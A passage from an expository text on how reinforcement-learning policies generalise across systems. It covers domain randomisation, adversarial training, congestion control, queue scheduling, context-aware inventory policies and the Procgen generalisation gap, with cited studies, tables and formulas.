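| Hopper | 1,182 → 2,662 (+125%) | 472 → 1,636 (+246%) | 622 → 1,260 (+103%) |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,659 → 3,864 (−32%) | 5,592 → 3,656 (−35%) | 2,563 → 4,956 (+93%) |
| Ant | 6,336 → 6,743 (+6%) | 2,908 → 3,613 (+24%) | 2,155 → 2,741 (+27%) |

Randomisation helped in every comparison except those for Half-Cheetah in the 2020 study. The Hopper results are the most convincing, because the return at least doubled in both studies. The 2026 results come from only five runs per method, and the Half-Cheetah returns varied by around 1,500 points between runs. All these figures are averages over many systems, so they do not show how much return the broad policies lost on the default robot.

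In the 2020 Half-Cheetah experiment, the tuned policy averaged 5,659 over the range, so a single policy can score at least that much across those systems. The randomised policy scored 1,795 less, even though it had trained on exactly those systems. The need to cover the whole range with one policy therefore can't explain its lower score. Vinitsky and colleagues found that it had sacrificed performance everywhere else to do well at low friction. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomisation produced the most robust policy. The 2026 study found a large gain with a still wider range, so width alone does not explain the failure.

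Much of the tuned policies' shortfall on other systems probably comes from a mismatch between the training and test systems, as with the shop that moved from quiet to busy demand. The 2026 paper attributes the low returns to overfitting, but each policy had 30 million steps of experience in its own system, and the test systems had different physics.

The paper's own method trains only on the default system but adjusts the reward according to the policy's scores on 25 others. Its test returns were 927, 1,674, 3,992 and 2,566, comparable to those from randomisation, so scores alone seem to provide much of the useful information about other systems. However, the search took up to about 490 million training steps, compared with 50 million for randomisation. Some of the gain may also come from keeping the best of many policies at each stage. With so few runs, none of the method's differences from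 ordinary training or from randomisation was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

#### Inside and outside the range

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer and colleagues, 2018) distinguished interpolation, where the test systems resemble those in the training range, from extrapolation, where they lie outside it. Randomisation is meant for interpolation. The 2026 study also tested extrapolation by raising the multipliers to 4.5. Its reward-shaping method usually still worked when only one property went beyond 3, but its returns fell sharply when both did. Mehta and colleagues tested their puck-pushing policies on systems harder than any in training. Active sampling beat uniform sampling in all but one region of the test, so the choice of training systems can matter outside the training range too.

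### Training against an adversary

Designers who want good worst-case returns often train a second network, the adversary, to disturb the policy as harmfully as it can. In the version Vinitsky and colleagues studied, the adversary adds a small action to each of the policy's actions and receives the negative of the policy's reward. Designers don't have to list the robot's uncertain properties, but the added actions cannot reproduce the effect of every change in mass or friction.

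Training against a single adversary can also make a policy seem more robust than it is. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a robot walking east while an adversary creates wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always chooses north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. In their experiments, policies trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. The policies had overfitted to their training opponent, even though the set of allowed disturbances was the same for every adversary.

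Their remedy is to train several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. Policies trained against three adversaries stayed robust against adversaries from other runs. With five adversaries, Half-Cheetah's return was 12% higher than the tuned policy's on the range of masses and frictions, and 15% higher on the held-out systems. For Hopper and Ant, domain randomisation still did better. Hopper's held-out return rose up to three adversaries and then tended to decline, perhaps because each adversary got less training.

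### When only the appearance changes

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) distinguish randomising what a system looks like from randomising how it behaves in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*. If only the background colour changes, the best action stays the same, so one policy suits every system with no loss of performance. If friction changes, the policy may need to act differently.

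Randomising an environment's appearance can slow learning or prevent it. Slaoui and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole from images with randomly coloured backgrounds. When the backgrounds covered an eighth of all possible colours, the agent learned more slowly than one trained on a white background. When they covered half, it also ended up with a worse score. In a car-racing game where part of the background could take any colour, the agent trained on random colours failed to learn the task.

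Their alternative trains on a single background and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(s) - f(\phi(s)) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the same image with the background recoloured, and $f$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The penalty pushes the network to respond the same way to both images. The resulting agents learned the racing game and drove well on a wide range of backgrounds. Dropout gave only a small improvement on new backgrounds, and a weight penalty gave none. A single policy could have driven as well on every background as a policy specialised for it, so the randomised agent's failure was entirely a training problem. Like data augmentation, the method works only if the designer knows which features are irrelevant.

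### Congestion control

Computer networks provide the clearest measurements of how much performance a policy trained on a wide range of systems loses on a narrow range. A congestion-control rule decides how fast a computer sends data over a shared network. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast fills the queue at the slowest link and delays everyone. The system statistics include the link speed, the number of senders and the rules other senders follow.

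Winstein and Balakrishnan (2013), in *TCP ex Machina*, introduced Remy, a program that designs such rules automatically. The designer supplies a set of model networks, and Remy searches for the rule with the highest average of

$$\log(\text{throughput}) - \delta \log(\text{delay})$$

where throughput is the rate at which data arrives and $\delta$ sets how much delay matters. Remy does not train a neural network, but it searches for a policy in a partially observed decision process, and the set of model networks plays the same role as the range in domain randomisation.

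In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* (2014), Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues used Remy to compare rules designed for narrow and wide ranges of networks. Nobody can compute the best possible rule, so they first checked Remy's rules against an imaginary controller that knows the whole network and never lets a queue build up. On one fixed network with two senders, Remy's rule came within 5% of this ideal on throughput and within 10% on delay. Remy's failure to find the best rule is therefore unlikely to explain large differences between the narrow and wide designs, though it could explain small ones.

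#### Link speed

One rule was trained for link speeds from 1 to 1,000 megabits per second, and another for only 22 to 44. On the narrow range, the broad rule's throughput was within 3% of the narrow rule's, but its queueing delay was 46% higher. That increase may be small relative to the total delay. For example, if data takes 150 milliseconds to make a round trip and the narrow rule adds 10 milliseconds of queueing, the broad rule would increase the total by about 3%. Training on the wider range therefore sacrificed little, at least for senders who care mostly about throughput. One plausible reason is that acknowledgements return faster on a faster link, so even a fixed rule can respond to the link's speed.

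#### Number of senders

A rule designed for 1 to 100 senders came close to the ideal over most of that range, but its throughput was lower with few senders. A rule designed for one or two senders caused long queues when 100 senders shared the link, or repeated data loss when the queue had limited space. The best actions for few and many senders probably conflict. A lone sender should quickly take any spare capacity, but if a hundred senders do so at once, they overload the link.

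#### Competing traffic

The largest trade-off came from the behaviour of other senders. Sivaraman and colleagues designed one rule for networks where some senders might use TCP, the Internet's standard protocol, and another for networks where every sender used the new rule. Without TCP traffic, the rule that allowed for TCP had more than twice the queueing delay of the other. With TCP traffic, it had 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay than the other rule, which lost its share of the link to TCP. An engineer choosing between them needs to know how often TCP traffic will be on the link.

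Leaving out a detail of the network reduced performance less. A rule designed for one slow link, but used on a path with two, had 17% less throughput than a rule designed for both. It still averaged 7.2 times the throughput of Cubic, the standard rule on Linux.

#### Later learned controllers

These experiments all took place in simulation. Yan and colleagues later trained a controller called Indigo to imitate expert rules in emulated networks, and it performed well over the real Internet. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) compared learned controllers with Cubic and BBR, another widely used rule, in large-scale experiments. They found that controllers trained by reinforcement learning can use the available bandwidth while mostly keeping delays low. Both results suggest that learned rules can work outside the networks they trained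 on, but neither measures the effect of a wider training range as directly as the 2014 study did.

### Queues

Queues pose a similar problem, since a scheduler must choose which jobs to serve without knowing what will arrive next. Here, "unstable" can describe either a queue that grows without limit or a training method that gives very different policies from one run to the next.

Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, found the second kind of instability in deep Q-learning. They trained schedulers for a queue of ten classes of online comments waiting for a human reviewer, using 672 combinations of settings such as the learning rate. The cost of delay varied widely between the schedulers, although the rewards, random seeds, and training and test systems were the same for all of them. Training on a range of systems cannot have caused this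 variation, because there was only one system.

A simple formula beat the best of the 672. It builds on a classical rule that always serves the class with the highest value of

$$\text{service rate} \times \text{cost of a little more delay}$$

The reviewer first handles comments that are quick to check or that would do the most harm if left waiting. A classifier predicts the class of each comment, and the new formula corrects for how often the classifier confuses one class with another. The formula uses knowledge of the system that the learned scheduler had to discover from experience. The comparison shows how unreliable deep reinforcement learning can be even on a fixed system, but it does not test how either scheduler handles a change in arrival rates.

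#### How MaxWeight copes with unknown arrival rates

MaxWeight, the scheduling rule that favours long queues, needs no training range at all. Let $Q_j$ be the length of queue $j$, and let $\sigma_j$ be the number of jobs that a schedule $\sigma$ would serve from it. At each step, MaxWeight picks the available schedule that maximises

$$\sum_j Q_j \sigma_j$$

Walton and Xu illustrate the setting with two queues, each with its own server, and a third server that can help either one. Each server handles one job per step. Each available schedule serves two jobs from one queue and one from the other, so MaxWeight sends the third server to the longer queue.

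Suppose 1.8 jobs per step arrive at the first queue and 1.0 at the second. A tuned policy could send the third server to the first queue 90% of the time, giving the queues capacities of 1.9 and 1.1. If the arrival rates then swap, the second queue receives 1.8 jobs per step but can serve only 1.1, so it grows by about 700 jobs over a thousand steps. MaxWeight keeps both queues from growing indefinitely before and after the swap, because it sends the third server to the longer queue.

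The proof considers the sum of the squared queue lengths. If $\bar a_j$ is the average arrival rate at queue $j$, then, ignoring random fluctuations, the sum changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_j Q_j^2 = 2\sum_j Q_j(\bar a_j - \sigma_j)$$

Suppose that some mixture of the available schedules could serve every queue faster than jobs arrive, by a margin of at least $\varepsilon$. MaxWeight chooses the schedule with the largest $\sum_j Q_j\sigma_j$, so it does at least as well on this measure as the mixture would. Therefore

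$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_j Q_j^2 \le -2\varepsilon \sum_j Q_j$$

The sum falls whenever jobs are waiting, and falls faster when the queues are long. The arrival rates appear in the proof but not in the rule. They may change over time, as long as the servers could still keep up on average.

For keeping queues from growing without limit, then, MaxWeight loses nothing by covering all the arrival rates that the servers can handle. But it does need information about service rates. If jobs in some queues take longer than in others, the rule has to multiply each queue length by that queue's service rate, which someone has to know or estimate. Researchers have also applied MaxWeight to traffic signals, where it would need the rate at which cars clear each approach during a green phase, but not the demand pattern to which the first traffic controller was tuned.

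## Whether a policy can estimate the system instead

MaxWeight works for any arrival rates because the queue lengths contain all the information it needs. Few problems have such a rule, but a policy can often estimate the statistics of its system while it runs and act on them. If an adaptive policy learns these statistics quickly enough, designers don't have to choose between tuning it to one system and making it work across many.

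In the stock example, the shop can learn which system it faces at little cost if quiet and busy demand are equally likely at the start and it sees all demand, including missed sales. A single demand above 10 proves that the system is busy. A demand below 10 is twice as likely in the quiet system, so it halves the odds of the busy one. While every demand stays below 10, the best stock levels for the first four periods are 16, 14, 10 and 9.53. After a demand above 10, the best level is 18 from then on. On average, following these levels costs the shop at most about 11.7 more in total than knowing the system from the start, however long it stays open. The best fixed level costs an extra 3.75 on average in every period, so its total extra cost passes 11.7 in the fourth.

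Designers have three ways to give a policy this information:

- **Supplied statistics.** The policy receives the true context $c$ as an input alongside the state. A robot with a load sensor could receive the weight it is carrying.
- **Estimated statistics.** A separate statistical method computes an estimate $\hat c$ from data collected in use, and the policy treats it as the true value. A traffic controller could count cars. At 300 an hour, it would count about 50 in ten minutes, give or take 7 if they arrive independently.
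- **Inferred context.** A neural network condenses recent observations and actions into a few numbers that help the policy but need not match any physical quantity.

### One inventory policy for many products

In *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management*, Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues trained one policy on known statistics and then gave it estimates instead. Their shops are harder to run than the fictional one because orders arrive after a fixed or random delay of up to ten periods. Each leftover unit costs 1 per period, and each missed sale costs between 2 and 100. Average demand ranges from 2 to 12 units per period and may follow a cycle of up to seven periods, such as a weekly pattern.

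Training worked as follows:

1. The program drew a set of statistics from these ranges and simulated the resulting system.
2. In each of 100 situations from that system, it tried up to 16 promising order sizes, simulated what would follow over 21 periods, and picked the cheapest. It then drew new statistics.
3. After 5 million such situations, a neural network learned to predict the chosen order from the stock, the outstanding orders and the statistics.
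4. The program repeated the process with the improved policy, for five rounds in all.

This took about 16 hours. The researchers then compared the policy with two standard rules. A base-stock rule orders enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to a fixed level, and a capped base-stock rule also limits the size of each order. They tuned both rules separately to each test system, with full knowledge of its statistics. The table shows how much less the trained policy cost when it was given the same statistics.

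| Test systems | Saving against base-stock | Saving against capped base-stock |
|---|---|---|
| Steady demand, fixed delay, penalty 9 | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| Same, penalty 39 | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Same, penalty 69 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Same, penalty 99 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Cyclical demand | 7.2% to 8.8% | 4.1% to 4.4% |
| Random delays | 1.5% to 2.6% | 1.3% |

Under steady demand, most of the policy's advantage disappears when it is compared with the capped rule. The savings are larger under cyclical demand partly because neither rule was designed for it. Still, in every group, one policy on average matched or beat rules tuned to each of 803 systems, and it didn't do so by holding more stock. All three policies met nearly the same share of demand.

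#### When demand is unknown

In the next test, the policy had to estimate demand from sales, which understate demand whenever the shop sells out. To correct for this, the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use for patients who leave a study before it ends.

Suppose that over ten periods a shop sells 3 units four times, 8 units twice and 12 units once, each time with stock to spare, and sells out at 5 units in the other three. Demand exceeds 3 in 60% of periods. Among those periods, only the three without a sellout show the exact demand, which is 8 twice and 12 once, so the estimator splits the 60% in the same proportions. It assigns a probability of 40% to a demand of 3, 40% to 8 and 20% to 12. This gives an average demand of 6.8, compared with average sales of 5.5.

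The table shows how much less profit the policy made with estimates than with full knowledge, for steady demand and fixed delays.

| Length of run | Penalty 9 | Penalty 39 | Penalty 69 | Penalty 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 periods | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 500 periods | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 periods | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 periods | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

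These figures are averages over the whole run, so they include the early mistakes. At a penalty of 9, about two thirds of the loss over 2,000 periods comes from the first 200, and the loss after that is around 0.4%. The decline from left to right is less informative because the penalty in this test is also the revenue from a sale, so profits are larger at high penalties and a loss of the same size is a smaller share of them.

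At a penalty of 9, the policy with estimates earned 1.1% more over 1,000 periods than the base-stock rule with full knowledge. Even over 2,000 periods, it earned 0.8% less than the capped rule with full knowledge. In nearly every case, it beat the best of six methods designed to learn stock levels during use. With an average demand of 10, a seven-period delay and revenue of 5 per sale, it earned 39.9 per period over 200 periods, while the best of the six earned 36.7. It lost in a few cases with highly variable demand and a one-period delay.

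#### The cost of a wrong estimate

Temizöz and colleagues also give a bound on the cost of estimation error. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the true system and the one estimated in period $t$. It is the largest value, over all states and actions, of the difference in immediate cost plus the L1 distance between the transition probabilities multiplied by the highest cost of a period. Over $T$ periods, the average cost per period changes by at most

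$$\frac{w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_T d_T}{T}, \qquad w_t = \frac{T-t+2}{2}$$

The proof adapts the simulation lemma by replacing the true statistics with the estimates one period at a time. Each replacement changes the immediate cost and may also lead to a worse state for the remaining $T-t$ periods, so early errors have the largest effect.

Over long runs this bound is very loose. If the error is the same $d$ in every period, the bound is about $dT/4$. Even if the error shrinks as $d/\sqrt t$, the bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$. A second version replaces the weights $w_t$ with a constant $\kappa$, which requires the influence of past states to fade quickly enough whatever the system's statistics. With errors of $d/\sqrt t$, this second bound falls as $2\kappa d/\sqrt T$. The researchers don't prove that their inventory systems meet this condition, but the measured losses fall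 faster than $1/\sqrt T$.

The proof also holds the action fixed and changes the system, whereas in use the system stays the same and a wrong estimate changes the action. If a small change in the network's inputs changed its action sharply, the loss could exceed the bound. When the estimate is fixed and the policy is optimal for it, applying the simulation lemma in both directions gives a bound that does hold, but is twice as large. A trained network isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions.

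#### Wider and narrower training ranges

The researchers trained two more agents with the same settings. One, the narrow agent, trained on penalties up to 50. The other, the wide agent, trained on penalties up to 200 and average demand up to 25. The table gives each agent's cost relative to the capped base-stock rule when statistics are known, demand is steady and delays are fixed. Negative values mean the agent was cheaper.

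| Agent | Penalty 9 | Penalty 39 | Penalty 69 | Penalty 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | −0.9% | −1.0% | −0.2% | +2.9% |
| Standard | −0.9% | −0.9% | −0.7% | −0.5% |
| Wide | −0.3% | −0.7% | −0.6% | −0.4% |

The narrow agent beat the standard one by at most 0.1 points inside its range and did up to 3.4 points worse outside it. The wide agent lost a little in every column and more in harder systems. Where random delays let a later order arrive before an earlier one, its costs were 1.5% higher than the capped rule's, while the standard agent's were 1.3% lower. All these agents receive the statistics, so one policy could in principle be optimal throughout the range. The wide agent's losses are a training problem, and the researchers expect more computation to reduce them.

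The standard agent also remained cheaper than the capped rule slightly beyond its own limits. It cost 0.4% less at an average demand of 13, but 0.1% more at 15 and 6.9% more at 20. At a penalty of 125 it still cost 0.2% less, but at 150 it cost 0.9% more.

#### Against agents tuned to one system

An appendix compares the general policy with agents tuned to individual systems. The researchers chose 35 systems from all the test groups and trained a separate agent for each, with the same network and method. When the statistics were known, the general policy's average cost was only 0.2% higher than that of the separate agents. This difference directly measures how little tuning gained, but not how far the general policy is from the true optimum, because the separate agents are approximations too.

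Training the 35 agents took about six hours in total, compared with 16 for the general policy. At that rate, the general policy saves computation only if a shop has more than about 93 products or its statistics change often enough to require retraining.

### When supplying the context does not help

Giving a policy the true context as an extra input cannot lower the best achievable return, because the policy can always ignore it, but it can make training harder. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) compared hidden, supplied and inferred context on four simulated tasks. They varied the time between control steps for a pole on a cart, the length of a pendulum, the engine power of a car on a hill, and the torso mass of a four-legged robot called Ant.

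To infer the context, a small network called an encoder condenses up to 20 recent transitions into two numbers. In the predictive version, the encoder first learns to predict the next state, then stays fixed while the policy trains. In the joint version, it learns from the policy's training signal, so it keeps information that helps the policy act. The table gives the area under each learning curve on the training systems, which increases with both learning speed and final score.

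| Task | Hidden | Supplied | Inferred, predictive | Inferred, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,018 | 285,528 |
| Pendulum | −115,649 | −80,745 | −108,771 | −78,892 |
| Car on a hill | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 103,512 | 510,677 |
| Ant | 57,552 | −20,673 | 53,651 | 62,282 |

For the pole, context made almost no difference, so one policy seems to suit every system. For the car, it was essential because the engine power could be negative, which reverses the controls. A policy therefore needs the sign of the power to choose which way to push.

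In Ant, policies given the mass did much worse than policies from which it was hidden. The cause must lie in training. Input scale is one possibility, because the network receives a mass of 25 to 75 alongside joint angles that are usually close to zero. Training also lasted only 30,000 steps, so the result may reflect early learning more than the final policy. Ndir and colleagues report that Benjamins and colleagues had earlier found that direct access to the context doesn't always help.

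The choice of encoder also affected performance on unseen systems. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained only on the default system gets 1. In Ant, the joint version scored 1.05 and the predictive version 0.94, but for the car, the joint version scored 0.09 and the predictive version 0.59. An encoder that keeps only what the policy needed in training may discard something a new system requires.

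In 2018, Preiss, Hausman and Sukhatme explained in *Learning a System-ID Embedding Space for Domain Specialization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* why a policy shouldn't always estimate every statistic. In their example, a motor pushes a mass $m$ with a force of $g$ times the action, so the acceleration depends only on $g/m$. No amount of data on the motion can distinguish a strong motor with a heavy load from a weak motor with a light one, and the policy doesn't need to tell them apart. Their method trains one network in simulation, where the statistics are known, to condense them into a code, and a second network to estimate that code from the last 16 steps.

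Preiss and colleagues tried this on a running robot with 37 randomised properties, condensed into a code of eight numbers. A policy without context never reached high rewards. A policy that received all 37 values did about as well in training as one that received the code, but it did worse on new robots and earned negative rewards on some. They also rewarded the policy for moving in ways that made the system easier to identify, but saw no significant effect. Biedenkapp still lists among the field's open problems how to design networks and learning rules that use the context directly.

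### Generalising from a single training context

A policy normally has to train in many contexts to learn how to use the context. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) replace most of that experience with calculated estimates. If the system's equations are known, their derivatives show roughly how each recorded step would have gone in a slightly different context.

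Let $f^c(s,a)$ be the next state in context $c$, and $R^c(s,a,s')$ the reward. After a step in the training context $c_0$ with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the method creates an artificial step for the nearby context $c_0 + \Delta c$:

$$\bar s' = s' + \partial_c f\,\Delta c, \qquad \bar r = r + \big(\partial_c R + \partial_{s'}R\;\partial_c f\big)\,\Delta c$$

The policy receives the context as an input and trains on these altered steps. A one-dimensional version of one of the paper's test systems, with next state $s' = s + a + c$ and reward $s'c$, shows how accurate they are. From $s=0$ with $a=1$ and $c_0=0.5$, the next state is 1.5 and the reward is 0.75. For a context of 0.6, the method gives the exact next state, 1.6, and a reward of 0.95 instead of the true 0.96. For a context of 0.7, the error in the reward is 0.04, four times as large.

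The same pattern holds for long-run returns. Chapman and colleagues define a "context-enhanced Bellman equation", the usual equation linking a state's value to the values of the states that follow, written for the approximate systems. They prove that its solution differs from the true one by an amount proportional to $\lVert c - c_0\rVert^2$. If the approximate and true values differ by less than $\delta$, a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal in the approximate systems is within $2\delta + 2\epsilon$ of optimal in the real ones.

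The theorem requires a small discount factor. Even in the one-dimensional system above, if the policy's action can change as fast as the state does, $\gamma$ must be below one half, so rewards beyond the next few steps have little weight.

The experiments are more encouraging. The researchers compared their method, which trains on artificial data, with ordinary training and with training on real data from nearby contexts, which one would expect to do better. On a pendulum with an adjustable target, both artificial and real data clearly beat ordinary training, and artificial data did better than real data for some targets. On a running robot with an adjustable target speed, the two kinds of data did about equally well at most speeds, but ordinary training did best at the highest. On Ant, real data did better than artificial data for some walking directions.

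The version for training from samples assumes that transitions are deterministic and requires the context to be observable. It would have to be extended before it could help the traffic controller, because cars arrive at random.

### Dimensionless inputs

Some changes of context amount to a change of units. For a pendulum with its mass $M$ at the end of a rod of length $L$, and an angle $\theta$ measured from upright, a torque $u$ gives

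$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta + \frac{u}{ML^2}$$

where $g$ is gravity. Measuring time in units of $\sqrt{L/g}$ and torque in units of $MgL$ turns this into $\ddot\theta = \sin\theta + u$ for every pendulum. A policy that works in these units needs to learn only one system. To control a real pendulum, it converts the measured speed into the new units, chooses an action and converts that back into a torque.

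Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, generalise this with the Buckingham Π theorem, by which a relation among $d$ physical quantities involving $k$ basic dimensions, such as mass, length and time, can be rewritten with $d-k$ dimensionless quantities. They trained controllers for one pendulum and for one pole on a cart, then changed the masses and lengths without further training. The controllers with dimensionless inputs worked over a wider range of these changes than the ordinary ones, especially for the pole on a cart.

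The wider range still had limits, probably because a real motor's maximum torque doesn't grow with the pendulum. In the new units, a heavier pendulum has a weaker motor, which makes it a different system. The conversion removes the need to train on many contexts, but it requires the current mass and length, and Charvet and colleagues consider this requirement the method's main weakness. The conversion also wouldn't help the shop, where doubling $L$ just doubles the best stock level, because the shop doesn't know $L$.

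### Radio access networks

Mobile networks are a practical case, because an operator may run thousands of cells that differ in layout, equipment and traffic. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy for link adaptation, the choice of how densely to pack data into each transmission. Packing too much causes errors and retransmissions, while packing too little wastes capacity. The standard rule raises an estimate of signal quality after each successful transmission and lowers it after each failure.

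Their policy uses both supplied and measured context: fixed facts about the site, such as antenna type and frequency, slowly changing ones, such as traffic load, and fast-changing measurements of the radio channel. They trained it on simulated networks with randomised conditions. In simulated 5G tests, it achieved about 10% more throughput than the standard rule when there was always data to send, and about 20% more when users moved fast.

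It also matched specialised reinforcement-learning policies under constant traffic, and achieved up to four times their throughput in tests with bursts of mobile broadband traffic and up to twice their throughput in mixed traffic. No policy can outperform the best policy for a given set of conditions, so gains that large mean that the specialised policies were either running outside their training conditions or badly trained. The result under constant traffic is better evidence that the general policy lost little performance by being general.

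Demirel and colleagues point out that the measurements may be delayed, missing or unsupported by a user's phone, and that different inputs go out of date at different speeds. Part of the context may therefore be wrong by the time the policy uses it.

### When estimates come too late

Estimation needs informative data, and a policy's own actions can limit how much it gets. If the fictional shop stocks 9 and sees only its sales, it is 5.5 times as likely to sell out in a busy period as in a quiet one. Selling out multiplies the odds that the system is the busy one by 5.5, whereas seeing the full demand might have settled which system it was. The inventory policy partly avoids this problem by assuming the largest average demand in its training range until it has a first sale or some stock left over.

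Delivery delays make demand harder to estimate, because a shop with no stock gets no information about demand until its first delivery. After that, the estimate can improve quickly. In one example with highly variable demand, the estimated average was close to the true average after roughly 20 periods.

A system's statistics can also change before the policy has estimated them well. Suppose a random draw every few periods makes the fictional shop quiet or busy with equal odds, and the shop knows when each draw happens and sees all demand. The best fixed level still loses 3.75 per period compared with knowing the system. Estimating again after each draw loses 1.17 per period if draws are ten periods apart, 3.08 if they are three apart and 3.50 if they are two apart. If there is a draw every period, estimation is no better than the best fixed level.

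When demand drifts and nobody announces the changes, the shop must also decide how much old data to keep. An average over the last $n$ periods has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of demand. If the true average moves by $\delta$ per period, the estimate lags by about $\delta n/2$. The mean squared error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\delta^2 n^2}{4}, \qquad \text{smallest at} \quad n = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

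With $\sigma = 5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the best window is 17 periods and the typical error is about 1.5 units. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window grows to 79 periods, but the error falls only to about 0.7.

The inventory study did not test this case. It assumes that the statistics stay fixed while the policy acts, and it leaves demand that is both unknown and changing to future work. The Kaplan–Meier estimator weights all periods equally, so if demand shifted after 1,000 fully observed periods, after another 100 the estimated average would have moved only 9% of the way to the new one.

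An accurate estimate can also mislead if the real system is outside the family the designer assumed. The inventory policy receives only the mean and standard deviation of demand. Demand that is 0 or 10 with equal odds has a mean and standard deviation of 5, and so does exponentially distributed demand with a mean of 5. The policy can't distinguish them, but the best stock level for the fictional shop would be 10 for the first and about 11.5 for the second.

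Some departures from the family are obvious. The inventory policy has no inputs for delivery times over ten periods or demand cycles longer than seven, so it can't produce a valid order in those cases. When average demand is 20, it still produces valid orders, and the only sign of a problem is the higher cost.

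## What a measured gap does and does not show

The generalisation gap doesn't show how high the training and test returns are. The returns in this table are invented.

| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| A | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 9.8 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

A and B have the same small gap, but B does well on new systems and A has barely learned anything. C has the largest gap and also the best test return. Some of what C learned works only on the training systems, which widens the gap, but the rest works slightly better on new systems than what B learned. An engineer who chose by the gap alone would reject C and could not tell A from B.

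Real agents show the same patterns. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which of 200 Procgen levels an agent should play next. One gave every level an equal chance. Another favoured levels where the agent predicted future reward poorly. A third favoured levels that a simple classifier struggled to identify from the agent's internal signals. The table gives average scores in two of the games.

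| Levels favoured in training | Leaper, training | Leaper, test | Dodgeball, training | Dodgeball, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Poorly predicted | 7.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Hard to recognise | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

In Leaper, two cases have the same gap of 0.1 but test scores of 7.1 and 2.7. In Dodgeball, the case with the smallest gap has the worst test score, and the case with the best test score has a gap of 2.9. Across all 16 games, favouring hard-to-recognise levels gave the smallest gap and the lowest test score.

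When all levels were equally likely, the classifier identified the exact training level 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The gap tended to be larger when levels were easier to recognise, with a correlation of 0.6. This supports the idea that agents memorise levels, but a small gap isn't necessarily a good target. Garcin and colleagues point out that removing all information from the training data would close the gap and make the agent equally bad everywhere.

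### A random baseline

Measuring the reward random actions earn is a simple way to tell policy A from policy B. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Abhisek Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 unseen levels. A policy that chose uniformly at random among the 15 actions played the same levels.

Keshari also tested each trained agent with both sampled and greedy evaluation. A PPO policy assigns a probability to every action. Sampled evaluation draws an action from those probabilities, while greedy evaluation always takes the most likely one. The table gives average returns on unseen levels over six runs, and the last column shows the gap under sampling.

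| Game | Random actions | Sampled | Greedy | Gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

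Miner and Heist have nearly the same gap under sampling. But the Miner agents scored 5.1 times the random baseline on unseen levels, while the Heist agents did no better than chance. The reward for a Heist level is either 10 or 0, so the average scores imply that the agents finished about 29% of unseen levels and random actions finished about 32%.

The same Miner agents scored below the baseline in all six runs under greedy evaluation. Whether these agents seem to play well or worse than chance therefore depends on the action-selection rule. Greedy evaluation gave higher returns in all six FruitBot runs, though.

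One likely reason for the greedy failures is that the agents keep repeating a mistake, like the classifier that kept outputting "shirt". Keshari also tested another explanation. Several of the 15 actions do the same thing, so even if an agent is most likely to go left, that probability may be split between three actions, making a different move the single most likely action. But adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing didn't help, and returns stayed at 0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist. This makes the first explanation more plausible, and that explanation fits the view that uncertainty about the system causes part of the gap. However, these agents trained for only 8 million steps, and better-trained ones may benefit less from randomness.

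Few researchers deliberately choose the rule for selecting an agent's actions during testing. Keshari checked the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects and found that eleven of them test agents on unseen levels. All eleven sample the actions of agents like these, but in nine of them the test code doesn't set this explicitly.

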